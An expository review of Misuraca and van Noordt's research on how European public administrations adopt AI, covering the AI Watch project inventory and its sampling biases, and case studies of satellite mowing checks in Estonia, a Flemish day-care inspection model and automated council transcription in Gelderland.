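# Gianluca Misuraca and Colin van Noordt's papers on AI in European government

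## The authors, the Commission's AI Watch project and the questions they asked

Gianluca Misuraca and Colin van Noordt are researchers in digital government, the study of how public bodies adopt information technology and what results. Between 2019 and 2024 they published a series of papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in European public administration. They wanted to know which AI projects governments were running, what had allowed some organisations to introduce AI, and whether public services changed afterwards. Most of the papers grew out of AI Watch, a service that the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up to monitor AI in Europe. Misuraca led its work on the public sector and van Noordt worked with him, so the two analysed a collection of projects that they had helped to compile.

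### AI Watch

The European Commission published a strategy on AI in April 2018 and followed it in December with a Coordinated Plan, agreed with the member states. Much of the motive was economic. In the plan, the Commission said Europe was behind in private investment in AI and at risk of a brain drain and of becoming "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". It wanted public and private investment to reach €20 billion a year over the next decade, and it raised its own research funding for AI to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020.

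In a passage of the plan reproduced in the Joint Research Centre's data catalogue, the Commission and the member states committed to agreeing on common indicators during 2019, with the support of AI Watch. The indicators were to cover the uptake of AI and the success of national strategies. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, developed AI Watch with DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. AI Watch started work in the same month as the plan, and its staff monitored Europe's industrial and research capacity in AI, the policies of the member states, and the uptake and impact of the technology. It operated until 2022, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page, and was followed by the Commission's Scientific AI Hub. The projects it collected therefore date almost entirely from before the spread of chatbots built on large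 language models.

The public sector had a task of its own within AI Watch. Misuraca and van Noordt (2020), in *AI Watch Artificial Intelligence in public services*, gave the reason: outside government the potential of AI was "quite clear and compelling", and nobody could yet say the same of its uses inside government. They listed three things that the task had to deliver:

1. information on what the member states were doing with AI in public services;
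2. a method for identifying the risks, opportunities, drivers and barriers of such use, and for assessing its impact;
3. guidelines and a general roadmap for introducing AI in public services.

The first of these produced the inventory of public-sector AI projects that several of the papers rely on. By mid-2020 it held 230 cases from the 27 member states, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The team also surveyed the member states in January 2020 and held a two-day workshop in Brussels the next month. Almost 60 people took part, including officials from about 20 national governments.

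Misuraca and van Noordt described their subject as governance "with and of" AI, meaning that governments use AI in their own work and also write the rules for everyone else's use of it. Their papers deal mostly with governments as users. One stated purpose of the evidence was to "promote the use of AI in the European public sector", so AI Watch had some incentive to look for good examples of the use it was monitoring. In the same report, though, Misuraca and van Noordt warned that positive effects were far from straightforward, and their papers are often less enthusiastic about AI than the policy documents around them.

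### The two authors

Misuraca was a senior scientist in the JRC's Digital Economy Unit in Seville and led AI Watch's task on the public sector. He had already written about why digital government disappoints, including in a 2014 article with Alberto Savoldelli and Cristiano Codagnone on what they called the e-government paradox. He later left the JRC and by the end of 2023 was at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, according to the defence notice in Tallinn University of Technology's *Public Value Creation with Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Public Administration* (2023).

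Van Noordt was a visiting master's student in Seville from January to June 2019, enrolled in a joint degree of the universities of Leuven, Münster and Tallinn. Anu Masso of Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) was his academic thesis supervisor, and Misuraca supervised his research at the JRC. According to RegHorizon's *Colin van Noordt* profile, he then worked for AI Watch as an external expert while doing a doctorate at TalTech, and moved to the Dutch Court of Auditors in 2023 to study the use of algorithms and cloud services.

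Van Noordt defended his doctoral thesis, *Public value creation with Artificial Intelligence technologies in public administration*, on 1 December 2023. Masso was his supervisor, and Misuraca was one of two co-supervisors. The thesis is based on six papers, three of them written with Misuraca.

So one person led the official task, co-wrote the papers and co-supervised the thesis that drew on them. This is fairly common in doctoral research, and it gave the authors access to governments that outsiders would have struggled to get. It also means that the people who counted the projects had a large say in which ones were listed. Anys Boukli helped with the early mapping and data gathering, Francesco Molinari helped to review the findings, and the JRC sent the 2020 report to internal and external reviewers, but this was not the same as having a second team collect the cases again from scratch.

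### The papers in order

The joint papers that concern the use of AI in government are these:

- ePart, a conference on electronic participation, 2019. In a short paper on three chatbots, run by public bodies in Latvia, Vienna and Bonn, the authors asked which organisational changes came with the new technology.
- EGOV-CeDEM-ePart, a conference on digital government, August and September 2020. Van Noordt, Medaglia and Misuraca (2020), in *Stimulating the Uptake of AI in Public Administrations*, asked what governments planned to do to get AI into their own offices.
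- ICEGOV, a conference on electronic governance, September 2020. Misuraca, van Noordt and Boukli (2020), in *The use of AI in public services*, asked where in the EU public services already used AI.
- ICEGOV again, at the same meeting. Van Noordt and Misuraca (2020), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence technologies in public services*, asked how one could assess what such systems do.
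- *Social Science Computer Review*, online in December 2020 and in print in 2022. Van Noordt and Misuraca (2022), in *Exploratory insights on artificial intelligence for government in Europe*, asked which conditions enable a public body to adopt AI. They studied three projects, and the article came out of van Noordt's master's thesis.
- *Government Information Quarterly*, 2022. In *Artificial intelligence for the public sector*, which TalTech lists among van Noordt's publications, the two went back to the inventory and asked which tasks of government AI serves: policy making, public service delivery or internal management.
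- *Research Handbook on Public Management and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024. Van Noordt, Misuraca and Mergel (2024), in *Analysis of driving public values of AI initiatives in government in Europe*, asked which public values lie behind AI projects. Public value is the benefit that a public body's work brings to citizens and society, beyond savings for the body itself. Van Noordt was also a co-editor of the handbook.

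The JRC's policy reports are separate from the papers, though they share some authors and cases. The JRC publishes them for policymakers, and they are longer and make more recommendations. The July 2020 report overlaps most with the papers because it presents the inventory in full. Misuraca did not co-write the later reports. *AI Watch. Beyond pilots* (Molinari, van Noordt and colleagues, 2021) dealt with how to make AI last in public services. *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues, 2022) is a new survey of the field, and *Road to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Manzoni, Medaglia and colleagues, 2022) is a handbook. The text and year behind a figure credited to "AI Watch" matter, because the inventory held 82 cases in the spring of 2019 and nearly three times as many a year later.

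### What governments said they would do

The paper on national strategies gives the political background to the others. Van Noordt and colleagues read the 13 official AI strategies that European governments had published by 25 February 2020 and that were available in a language the team could work in. They noted every measure meant to bring AI into the administration and grouped these into 17 kinds, with at least two authors discussing each categorisation. They then sorted the 17 kinds using Evert Vedung's "carrots, sticks and sermons", an old scheme from policy studies that separates money and other incentives from rules and from persuasion or training.

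Nine of the 17 kinds of measure were sermons, five were sticks and three were carrots. Ten of the 13 strategies included plans for better access to data within government, and nine included awareness campaigns. Only four set aside funding for AI projects in the public sector, including Denmark's, which had €27 million for trials in municipalities and regions. Only Estonia considered a general law on AI.

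Some of the classifications are debatable. The authors counted ethical frameworks as sticks, although these are often voluntary codes of conduct, which they had placed among the soft instruments. Moving ethical frameworks to that group would strengthen their result. A more serious limit is that a strategy is a statement of intent. The authors also left out measures that governments had announced in other documents, such as digital government strategies, so a country may have been doing more than its AI strategy suggests. Van Noordt and his colleagues suggested that campaigns and training might achieve little without money and legal changes, but they had no data on effects to test this.

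### What earlier research on e-government had found

In the 1990s many people had similar hopes for the internet, expecting it to make the state faster, more open and less divided into separate offices. Scholars of e-government, the use of information technology to run public administration and deal with citizens, described this progress in stages. A public body would first put information online, then exchange messages with citizens, then let them complete whole transactions, and finally join its services with those of other bodies. Someone opening a shop, for example, would no longer have to visit five offices.

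Much of this did not happen. Many bodies stayed at the most basic stage, with websites that told people where to go and which form to bring. Donald Norris and Christopher Reddick, writing about American local government in 2013, argued that this was because transactions take far more work and money than putting information online. Kenneth Kraemer and John King had argued in 2006 that information technology in government tends to support the practices and distribution of power already in place. In this view, the people in an office decide what the computer is for, and they usually choose something close to what they were already doing.

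AI may differ from earlier technology in government because officials can hand part of a decision over to it, whereas earlier systems mostly stored and delivered information. Van Noordt and colleagues named this as the feature that sets AI apart. But Kuno Schedler and colleagues found in 2019 that the barriers to innovation in government stay the same whatever the innovation is, and van Noordt and Misuraca started from that position in their article on adoption. They treated AI as one more innovation in the public sector, then looked for anything about it that the older theory failed to cover. This approach is sensible because it lets researchers use decades of work on why offices accept or resist new tools, but researchers who start with a list of familiar factors will tend to find the ones on their list.

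### Adoption, antecedents and two kinds of change

A few terms recur in all the papers, and a town that issues parking permits to its residents can illustrate them.

An organisation adopts a system when it decides to take it up and introduces it into its work. A town adopts permit software, for example, when the council decides to buy it and the clerks start processing applications with it. If the clerks go back to paper two years later, the town has adopted the software but not achieved lasting use. The difference matters because governments have cancelled several AI systems after a promising start.

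Antecedents are conditions that help an organisation take up an innovation (drivers) or hinder it (barriers). A neighbouring town that already runs the software and is willing to share its experience is a driver, while a lack of money is a barrier. The authors took their list of antecedents from a 2016 review by Hanna de Vries and colleagues, who grouped them by whether they arise in the organisation's surroundings, the organisation itself, the innovation or the individuals involved. For the parking office, these might be a new law, the money available, software that is easy to try out, and a clerk determined to get it adopted.

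First-order change is automation or a small adjustment that leaves the existing procedure in place. For example, residents of the town now save time by filling in the permit form on a screen instead of on paper, but a clerk still checks the same documents.

Second-order change is a redesign of the procedure, the service or the way of governing itself. The town already knows who lives where and has access to the register of cars, so it stops asking for applications and renews each permit until the holder moves away. For this to happen, the rules have to change, offices have to agree to share data, and some clerks will need different work. These changes may be harder to make than the software. Misuraca had worked on this distinction with Gianluigi Viscusi in 2015, before AI Watch existed, and it let the authors ask whether an AI system had changed a service or only sped it up.

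Van Noordt and Misuraca defined AI by ability rather than technique, as applications with "capabilities, such as perception, learning or understanding, commonly regarded as human-like", a wording that follows Bernd Wirtz and colleagues (2019). This covers software that transcribes speech, recognises mown fields in satellite images or predicts which nursery needs an inspection. The definition is vague, because what people commonly regard as human-like shifts as they get used to machines doing it. Van Noordt and Misuraca acknowledged that their way of defining AI might limit how far their findings apply to such a mixed set of technologies. The strategies paper instead uses an OECD definition, which puts more weight on predictions, recommendations and decisions, and the 2020 report points readers to the JRC's own definition. In practice, most of the early cases were on the list because a member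 state had reported them as AI.

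## What the counts of AI projects show

The AI Watch team gathered its first 82 projects between February and May 2019, and van Noordt and Misuraca later chose the projects for their interview study from this list. In the ICEGOV mapping paper, Misuraca and colleagues covered 85 applications in 15 member states. The JRC's July 2020 report, by Misuraca and van Noordt, lists the 230 projects the team had found by February of that year. The ICEGOV paper came out two months after the report but has the shorter list, so the inventory appears to shrink if the two are read in order of publication.

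All these lists concern governance "with" AI, as when a tax office uses software to choose which returns to inspect. Misuraca and van Noordt thought policymakers and researchers had paid far more attention to government as a regulator of AI than as a user. They cited a review by Desouza and colleagues in which only 59 of 1,438 articles on AI from 2000 to 2019 dealt with the public sector.

Of the 18 governments that answered AI Watch's survey in January 2020, 12 had set aside money for AI in their own offices, and 13 had at least one unit working on its uptake, its effects or new rules for it. Seven had a regulatory sandbox, a protected setting in which developers can test AI before its wider release. None had, in the previous five years, passed a law on the public sector's use of AI.

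### How projects got onto the list

The team first read every country's main policy and strategy documents, then consultancy reports, datasets and public websites such as the forum of the European AI Alliance. Representatives of the member states checked the resulting list of projects and sent in others that the team had missed, some through the survey.

Misuraca and van Noordt left out projects that private organisations ran without a government partner, although they knew of many in health and transport. They also dropped some projects as too immature, because they wanted mostly cases of actual use. Even so, several of the remaining projects were pilots or proofs of concept, and comparatively few were in full use.

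They wrote that the inventory was "by no means a representative sample" because of biased collection methods. The team could miss a project if the documents about it were not in English, if officials called it "data science" instead of AI, or if a government's own report was incomplete. They thought the list probably understated the total number of projects.

The figures by country support them. The Netherlands had 19 projects, Portugal 18, Denmark 16 and Estonia 14. Germany had five and Malta eight, though the Maltese state probably doesn't use more AI than the German one. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg had one project each, and none of them had answered the survey. The 18 countries that did answer account for 173 of the 230 projects, or almost ten each, while the other 12 average fewer than five. Governments that are active in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey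 about it, so differences in reporting may not explain the whole gap. But a country's total clearly depends in part on whether someone in its administration was in touch with AI Watch.

National bodies ran 132 of the projects, local bodies 70 and regional bodies 23, and five projects crossed borders. Europe has far more municipalities than ministries, and Misuraca and van Noordt believed that local projects were widespread but that they had not yet found most of them.

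### What the projects were for

The team sorted each project by its purpose, using five categories that Engstrom and colleagues had developed in 2020 for a study of US federal agencies:

- *Public services and engagement* covers tools that serve citizens and businesses or communicate with them, such as chatbots, job matching for unemployed people and transcripts of political hearings for people with hearing difficulties.
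- *Enforcement* covers tools that help to apply existing rules, for example by detecting fraud or reading the number plates of badly parked cars.
- *Internal management* covers tools for running the organisation itself. The Swedish land registry has a system that reads old handwritten documents and turns them into digital text.
- *Regulatory research, analysis and monitoring* covers tools that give policymakers information. In Tallinn, cameras with image recognition count the vehicles on the road, and the city uses the data to plan transport.
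- *Adjudication* covers tools that grant benefits or rights or help officials to do so. An algorithm in Warsaw assigns children to nurseries on the basis of data from their parents.

The team also estimated how much change each project could bring. The lowest rating, incremental change, is close to first-order change. The higher ratings are, in ascending order, changes to existing practices, new kinds of service that would be impossible without AI, and large reforms of policy and governance.

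| Purpose | Projects | Share of all projects | Projects rated above incremental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public services and engagement | 87 | 38% | 33 |
| Enforcement | 47 | 20% | 34 |
| Internal management | 45 | 20% | 13 |
| Regulatory research, analysis and monitoring | 39 | 17% | 14 |
| Adjudication | 12 | 5% | 9 |

*Artificial intelligence for the public sector* (Van Noordt and Misuraca, 2022) discusses AI under three broader governance functions: policy making, public service delivery and internal management. The five purposes fit roughly into these three. If enforcement and adjudication count as service delivery, service delivery has 146 of the 230 projects (63%), internal management has 20% and policy making has 17%. If enforcement is counted separately, because fining a driver is arguably not a service to them, service delivery still comes first with 99 projects, and internal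 management stays ahead of policy making.

The projects classed as policy making also did less than that label suggests, mostly collecting, analysing or displaying data that might inform a decision. In Tallinn, for example, cameras count cars, but people at the city council still decide where bus lanes go.

Chatbots and related assistants were the most common type of AI, with 52 projects, followed by predictive analytics and simulation with 37. (These figures are from the report's tables; a passage of its text has 51 and 36.) Computer vision and rule-based decision systems had 29 each. The team compared ten types of AI across ten fields of government, taken from a United Nations classification. Some types were heavily concentrated in particular fields. For example, 36 of the 52 chatbots were in general public services, which include tax and the legislature. Without them, this field would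 have 40 projects instead of 76, the same number as economic affairs and one fewer than health.

Prediction was most common in health, with 12 projects, while computer vision was most common in economic affairs. That field includes agriculture, where Estonia uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their grassland. Six of the 11 security tools were in public order and safety. Offices seem to use the type of AI that suits their work, such as chatbots for answering many similar questions and image recognition for inspecting large areas. But most of these combinations of field and AI type have a dozen projects or fewer across 30 countries, so a few new reports could change the ranking.

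The team expected less change from the most common uses of AI than from some less common ones. They rated 127 of the 230 projects as incremental, including 34 of the 52 chatbots, and three as radical. They expected much more change from enforcement and adjudication. Satellite images or cameras let inspectors check every field or parked car instead of a handful. Some adjudication tools let a public body grant a benefit before anyone applies for it.

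These ratings describe potential, and Misuraca and van Noordt conceded that it was often unclear what had changed after a government introduced a system. A project's rating may also depend on how its country presented it. Misuraca and van Noordt placed seven of Spain's 12 projects in the second-highest category and only one of Portugal's 18.

Finally, they coded the value each project was mainly meant to promote, as far as they could infer it from the descriptions. For 157 projects this was performance, meaning faster, cheaper or more reliable work. For 49 it was inclusion, such as making a service easier to use for people who struggle with the ordinary version. Only 24 were mainly meant to increase openness, for example by giving citizens more information.

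### What counts as AI

Any count also depends on how AI is defined. Misuraca and van Noordt defined it by the abilities of perception, reasoning and action. They left out the spam filters in office email, although these use machine learning, because nearly every public body has one and they would have far outnumbered everything else. But they included the Warsaw nursery system, under rule-based decision systems. As the report describes it, the algorithm uses data from the parents' forms to calculate a score and allocate places, which a program can do without learning from data. Defining AI as machine learning would mean including the spam filters and might mean excluding the nursery system.

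Both decisions are defensible. A list with thousands of spam filters would be useless for finding interesting projects, and parents in Warsaw have good reason to care how the algorithm works, whether or not it is called AI. But the total of 230 depends on which kinds of software are counted. Removing all 29 projects in the rule-based category would reduce it to 201, and including ordinary office software could add thousands.

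The ten types have the same problem on a smaller scale. Misuraca and van Noordt noted that most of the projects in other categories could also count as rule-based systems, as machine learning or as both. The category "Machine learning, deep learning" holds only projects that did not fit elsewhere, so its total of 17 does not measure how common machine learning was. They called the scheme a heuristic tool, which seems right, because it helps readers navigate the list but is a poor basis for fine comparisons between techniques.

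Other researchers have started from a wider category than AI. *The use of public sector data analytics in the Netherlands* covers how public bodies use data, and includes AI as one of several developments that make this possible, along with open data and the combination of datasets from different organisations. This avoids arguments over whether a given model is intelligent enough to count as AI, but a list of data projects cannot be compared with a list of AI projects until someone checks what each system does.

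### From a list to a claim about governments

Suppose public bodies in a hypothetical country have 100 AI tools for serving citizens and 100 for internal work, and they publicise 80% of the service tools and 20% of the internal ones. A researcher who finds every publicised tool will list 80 service tools and 20 internal ones, and may wrongly report that governments use AI four times as often for services as for internal work.

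The real inventory is open to the same error. It lists 87 projects for public services and engagement and 45 for internal management. If service projects were about twice as likely as internal ones to be listed, the true numbers would be roughly equal. Projects in the wider group of 146, which includes enforcement and adjudication, would have to be a little over three times as likely as internal ones to be listed for the true numbers to be equal.

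Differences of this size are plausible. A chatbot is useless unless citizens know about it, so the agency puts it on its website and often gives it a name, like Latvia's UNA, which answers questions about registering a company. A system that sorts malware at Norway's National Security Authority needs no publicity, and defence ministries have reasons to avoid it, which may be why the inventory has only four defence projects. But officials in the member states had also sent in projects, and they could see tools that outsiders could not. This will have reduced the bias, though the list doesn't show by how much.

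A list of this kind also cannot give an adoption rate, because it doesn't show how many public bodies have no AI and so no project to report. The sensible way to estimate the rate is to choose organisations or officials first and then ask them what they use. The Joint Research Centre later did something similar when it surveyed 576 public managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden. It asked how far their organisations had implemented AI projects in service delivery, internal operations and policy decisions, which are nearly the same three functions. Managers whose offices had no AI could say so. The managers' answers are still impressions, since a manager may not know about every tool the organisation uses or may call something AI that a colleague would not.

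The inventory is much better evidence for more modest claims. It shows that by early 2020 governments in all 30 countries had at least one project that they or the team regarded as AI, that the uses varied widely, and that tools for granting benefits existed but were uncommon among the projects people had heard of. It was also a good source of cases to study in depth.

### Later collections

The JRC compiled a second inventory for its 2022 landscape. Tangi and colleagues presented this as a step from "a more theoretical and anecdotal view to a more systematic analysis". The Commission's department for digital services now has its own collection, Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers blockchain as well as AI. In *Public Sector Tech Watch* (2024), Brizuela, Montino and colleagues counted 1,295 AI cases, of which 40%, or about 520, were in operation.

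Some of the increase from 230 cases to 1,295 in four years must be real, but the Commission had also been looking for longer and had more people to ask, so governments' use of AI did not necessarily grow more than fivefold. The share of cases in operation is more informative than the total because it shows how many are still plans or trials, or have ended. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has likewise found that government AI projects often stay in the pilot phase, and it names skills gaps and trouble obtaining and sharing good data among the difficulties governments face.

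The OECD's chapter *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions* draws on its own collection of 200 cases from 11 functions of government. Most are in public-facing services and internal operations, and fewer are in policy making. The 2020 inventory also includes few policy uses, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both collections probably miss the same cases. An analyst who uses a model to prepare options for a minister has little reason to announce it.

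The order of the other two functions is less certain. In *AI in European public administration*, an analysis of 1,805 cases, internal uses are slightly more common than those that face citizens. This apparent reversal of the earlier finding could come from how the projects were categorised. In the 2020 inventory, citizens deal directly with the tools for services and adjudication, which make up 99 projects, while inspectors, managers and analysts use the other 131. Internal uses were therefore already more common in that inventory when projects are sorted by user, and services come out ahead only when projects are sorted by purpose. Anyone comparing two collections has to check which way each was sorted.

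The collections are more consistent on openness. Effects on transparency and public participation are marginal among the 1,805 cases, and the OECD found few efforts to use AI to empower people outside government. Together with the 24 of 230 projects in the first inventory, this suggests that governments have mostly wanted AI to make their existing work faster or better. Governments would probably publicise projects that make them more open, so the usual bias would tend to overstate the number of these projects.

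Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, came after the first inventory, and the OECD still found only limited use of it among its 200 cases. Other sources show signs of wider use. *Analysis of the generative AI landscape in the European public sector* (Brizuela, Combetto and colleagues, 2025), a separate Commission report on the subject, covers among other things the guidelines and policies that administrations had adopted for it. The Joint Research Centre has found administrations experimenting with it for drafting documents, managing knowledge, processing information and delivering services. The first three are largely office work, so generative AI has probably moved the balance further towards internal use.

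A writing assistant also fits the old categories badly. A chatbot for company registration has one purpose, but an official can use the same writing assistant for a letter to a citizen, a staff rota and a policy paper. If a ministry gave that assistant to 5,000 officials, a collection of projects might count it as one case of internal management, or omit it if nobody thought of it as a project.

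## What helps and hinders adoption: three projects in Estonia, Flanders and Gelderland

For their article in *Social Science Computer Review*, van Noordt and Misuraca asked the people in charge of three of the 82 projects on the early AI Watch list how each had come about. An inventory of projects cannot show why one office introduced an AI system while a similar office did not. One of the three projects, SATIKAS, uses satellite images to check whether Estonian farmers have mown their grassland. The others are a Flemish model that picks out day-care services for inspection and AmberScript, which transcribes council meetings in the Dutch province of Gelderland.

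Misuraca and van Noordt chose the projects partly by country and partly by how much information they could get, taking into account the language and quality of the online documents. They read these documents, then held four interviews, averaging about half an hour, with project managers or the main contact for a project. One respondent on the Estonian project preferred to answer by email. The respondents then corrected the write-ups, and in June 2019 a focus group of AI Watch experts discussed the results at the JRC.

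The interview questions followed the four groups of factors from the review by Hanna de Vries and colleagues: environmental, organisational, innovation-related and individual. Van Noordt and Misuraca expected some factors to be specific to AI and put these in a fifth group. They concluded that the most important of these was data governance, the rules and routines by which an organisation collects, checks, shares and maintains its data.

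### SATIKAS in Estonia

Farmers who receive EU subsidies for grassland have to mow it within a set period. The Estonian Agricultural Registers and Information Board (ARIB) pays the subsidies and has to check that farmers mow on time. It relied on inspectors who visited the fields, and rising wages were making the visits more expensive.

The project began in 2011, when a few enthusiasts met informally. ARIB, the Tartu Observatory and the IT company CGI then developed the system through applied research, working with machine-learning specialists from the University of Tartu and a software research centre. The project received money from the European Regional Development Fund.

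NEREUS's *Sentinels Verify Agricultural Subsidies* (2018), a short account by Kaupo Voormansik of the observatory and Kai Raudvere of ARIB, explains how SATIKAS works. Each season, from May to October, the system uses more than 100 radar images and more than 50 optical images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. The software arranges the measurements for each field by date, and neural networks detect the change that mowing causes. Radar is especially useful because it works through cloud. According to *Advancing urban and agricultural monitoring using Sentinel-1 synthetic aperture radar data*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from the University of Tartu, mowing and ploughing each leave a distinct "fingerprint" in a series of radar images. A public map shows mown fields in green and unmown ones in red, which also reminds farmers who have forgotten to mow.

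The developers needed examples of fields whose condition they already knew. They got these from some of the farmers' fields and from ARIB's old inspection logs, and added weather data. The satellite images caused trouble at first because the formats kept changing and some images arrived twice. The data also became too large for ARIB's own computers, so the team moved to the state environmental agency's infrastructure.

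Some senior officials at ARIB doubted that the project would succeed, but they let it continue as an experiment. Some staff feared a "Big Brother State" and others feared for their jobs. ARIB had staff supply data for verification and assess the results, and trained them in how the system worked. Opinions improved once the first results were good. ARIB told van Noordt and Misuraca that the field inspectors had come to see their fears as unfounded, because the agency still needed them.

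This was in 2019. In the 2018 account, ARIB used SATIKAS to decide which fields to visit, but the developers' ultimate goal was "totally replacing field visits". The account also gives the economic benefit as nearly €500,000 a year, from subsidies that ARIB would otherwise have paid to farmers who had not met the rules. EARSC, a trade association for remote-sensing companies, describes the system as covering all registered grassland and replacing on-the-spot checks of mowing.

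Mowing detection was the first step towards a broader land-monitoring system, which ARIB has since built. Eesti Põllumajandus (2022) reported that the new system would almost eliminate on-site checks for area-based payments, except where other data could not settle the question. In 2023 some 13,000 applicants claimed payments for almost a million hectares. Maaleht (2023) reported that ARIB now checked many requirements from satellite data and made far fewer sample visits, although the old procedure continued for some older schemes. On grassland, according to Karja (2023), the agency looks for signs of mowing or ploughing and sends an inspector only if necessary. Farmers can also answer a query by sending a location-tagged photo through an app called Iva. According to Põllumehe Teataja (2023), they can do this at a convenient time and without fear of an immediate penalty.

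Satellite checks have therefore lasted and spread, and they have changed the procedure as well as speeding it up. ARIB used to inspect a sample of fields and penalise the breaches it found. It can now monitor every field and warn farmers in time. It is less clear whether the assurance about jobs has held. Fewer visits may mean fewer inspectors, or the same inspectors may have moved to other work, and we can't tell which from interviews held in 2019.

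Komisarenko, Voormansik and colleagues have since developed a deep-learning model for the detection task with a "reject option", which lets it leave doubtful cases undecided. This is sensible when a wrong answer could cost a farmer money.

### The day-care model in Flanders

A regional health care inspectorate visits day-care services on behalf of Kind en Gezin, the Flemish agency for children and families. The inspectorate could make only a limited number of visits, so the agency wanted to direct inspectors to the services most likely to need a visit.

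At the end of 2013 the agency designed a predictive model with IBM, but legal and organisational changes in 2014 made it unsuitable. The agency started again with a pilot that year and released the new model in 2017.

The developers trained the new model on past cases from the agency's own databases and the inspectorate's records. They used logistic regression and XGBoost, the two methods that had done best in early tests. Logistic regression weighs several factors to estimate a probability, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A data science team from the Flemish welfare department helped analyse text, and a consultancy gave some support with the software.

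Employees built much of this in their spare time. The agency could have found a little money for it, but they kept the project small and called it an experiment to avoid resistance. Staff were generally keen on technology, but the agency still had to present the model as a help to them and make clear that it would not replace them or check whether they were doing their jobs well. The agency involved them throughout and showed them statistical evidence that the predictions were valid. Van Noordt and Misuraca thought this combination had won people over.

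Using the data meant extra work under the EU's data protection law, and this work continued after the model was released. If the agency neglected the data, the predictions would become less accurate, and staff might then lose trust in its other data projects too.

Another difficulty is that a model of this kind learns where inspectors found problems in the past, which may differ from where the problems are, since there are no findings for services they did not visit. In *Small kids, big data*, the main published account of the project, Bongers and colleagues (2018) warned that having large amounts of linked data does not guarantee that policy will address social problems, or that researchers will be able to measure its effects.

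### AmberScript in Gelderland

The province of Gelderland publishes video recordings of its council meetings. Its clerks used to write the transcripts or summaries themselves, and when the province hired an outside firm, the text could take more than three months to arrive. In 2018 it adopted AmberScript, a speech recognition tool that produces text for subtitles and summaries.

Part of the reason was legal. A 2016 European directive required public bodies to make their websites accessible to people with disabilities, and the Netherlands was changing its law to match. The new rules were not yet in force, but the province agreed with their aim and wanted to be ready early. It also often tried out new technology.

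Gelderland could buy automatic transcription from WebCast, a supplier it had used for more than 12 years, so it did not have to develop anything itself. WebCast hosts recordings of meetings for over 150 provincial and municipal bodies. It worked with AmberScript to train a speech model on more than 1,000 hours of these recordings, matched with existing transcripts, and then offered automatic transcription to its customers as a paid extra. The province found an early version disappointing, discussed improvements with WebCast, and adopted the system only after adjustments and satisfactory pilots.

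Van Noordt and Misuraca reported no fears among the clerks. The clerks needed no training and were said to be saving a lot of time, though they still had to check the text for mistakes. However, this account of the clerks' views came from the respondent at AmberScript, which makes the software.

AmberScript in Gelderland and the Flemish model are less well documented after 2019 than the Estonian system, so the findings about those two projects are best read as a description of 2019. About 60 Dutch municipalities were using AmberScript that year.

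### The three projects compared

| Antecedents | SATIKAS | Flemish day-care model | AmberScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | Rising wages; research partners | Legal changes that ended the first model; help from other public bodies | Accessibility rules; long relationship with WebCast |
| Organisational | EU funding; doubtful managers who allowed an experiment; staff training | Very little money; staff involved throughout | A habit of trying new technology |
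| Innovation-related | Staff saw little value until the first results | Statistical evidence that it worked; presented as a help to staff | Easy to use; first version too poor |
| Individual | One ARIB official, "the soul of the development" | Employees who worked in their spare time | Little information |
| Specific to AI | Inspection logs; messy satellite data; too much data for ARIB's computers | Inspection records; data protection work; constant maintenance | Over 1,000 hours of recordings with transcripts |

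Van Noordt and Misuraca concluded that public bodies adopt AI under much the same conditions as other innovations. Good data was crucial, but so were partners, managers who allowed experiments and users who trusted the results. They advised governments to work on several of these conditions at once instead of concentrating on data. One respondent thought that too much data could do harm, because a model might find correlations that do not exist in reality.

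I would separate two claims here: that good data is necessary, and that it is not enough.

All three projects were adopted, so comparing them with each other cannot show that data is necessary for adoption, or that it is not enough. A researcher would also need to study projects that lacked good data and at least one that had it and still failed. Nor can the comparison show that enthusiasts who work in their spare time help adoption, since they may be just as common in projects that fail.

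The most useful evidence comes from two setbacks within the projects. The Flemish agency lost the first model it designed with IBM because the law and the organisation changed. It presumably had usable data, since it got as far as designing the model, so data alone was not enough. In Gelderland, the province, the supplier and the coming law were the same before and after the early version disappointed. The transcripts had to improve before the province would adopt the system, so the quality of the tool mattered even where the other conditions were favourable.

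Van Noordt and Misuraca acknowledged most of these limits. They warned that project managers might see their own innovation as a great success when others did not, and said they had not interviewed other civil servants who worked with the systems. They also had little information on organisational and individual factors and had not captured differences in history, institutions and culture. They called for research over longer periods because governments had cancelled several AI systems after adopting them.

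Data governance seems only partly specific to AI, since earlier e-government projects also needed offices to share data. AI does seem distinctive in needing examples to learn from. In all three projects, these came from work that people had already done, such as inspecting fields, inspecting day-care services and typing up meetings. An office that kept poor records of such work would have struggled to build a similar system.

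But it might still have been able to buy one. Gelderland used a model trained on recordings from a platform that many public bodies shared, so its own data governance mattered much less than ARIB's did. In 2023 van Noordt and Luca Tangi distinguished the capability to develop AI from the capability to use it, a distinction that fits these cases well. Good data is nearly essential for developing a system like this, while an office that buys one mainly needs to judge whether it works and check its mistakes.

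### Which barriers governments address

If adoption depends on many conditions, a government that works on only a few of them may be disappointed. In their 2020 comparison of 13 national strategies, van Noordt and colleagues had already found many soft measures and little funding. Ten governments planned pilot projects and eight planned general AI training for civil servants, but only five planned to revise procurement rules and only three planned to reform data-sharing laws.

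In the successor study, *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government*, Van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi (2023) read 26 strategies from 25 European countries, twice as many documents as in the earlier study. They used machine translation where they needed it. They marked 816 passages that proposed action to help the public sector itself use AI, and left out general measures such as more university courses in AI. Some passages belonged to more than one type, which gave 1,050 mentions in all.

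| Type of measure | Mentions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better access to data and better data management | 177 | 16.9% |
| Ethical principles and guidance | 126 | 12.0% |
| Partnerships with the private sector | 121 | 11.5% |
| Skills within the administration | 98 | 9.3% |
| Knowledge and awareness of AI | 87 | 8.3% |
| New or revised legislation | 87 | 8.3% |
| New teams or institutions | 80 | 7.6% |
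| Research on AI in government | 67 | 6.4% |
| Testing of AI | 66 | 6.3% |
| Funding | 49 | 4.7% |
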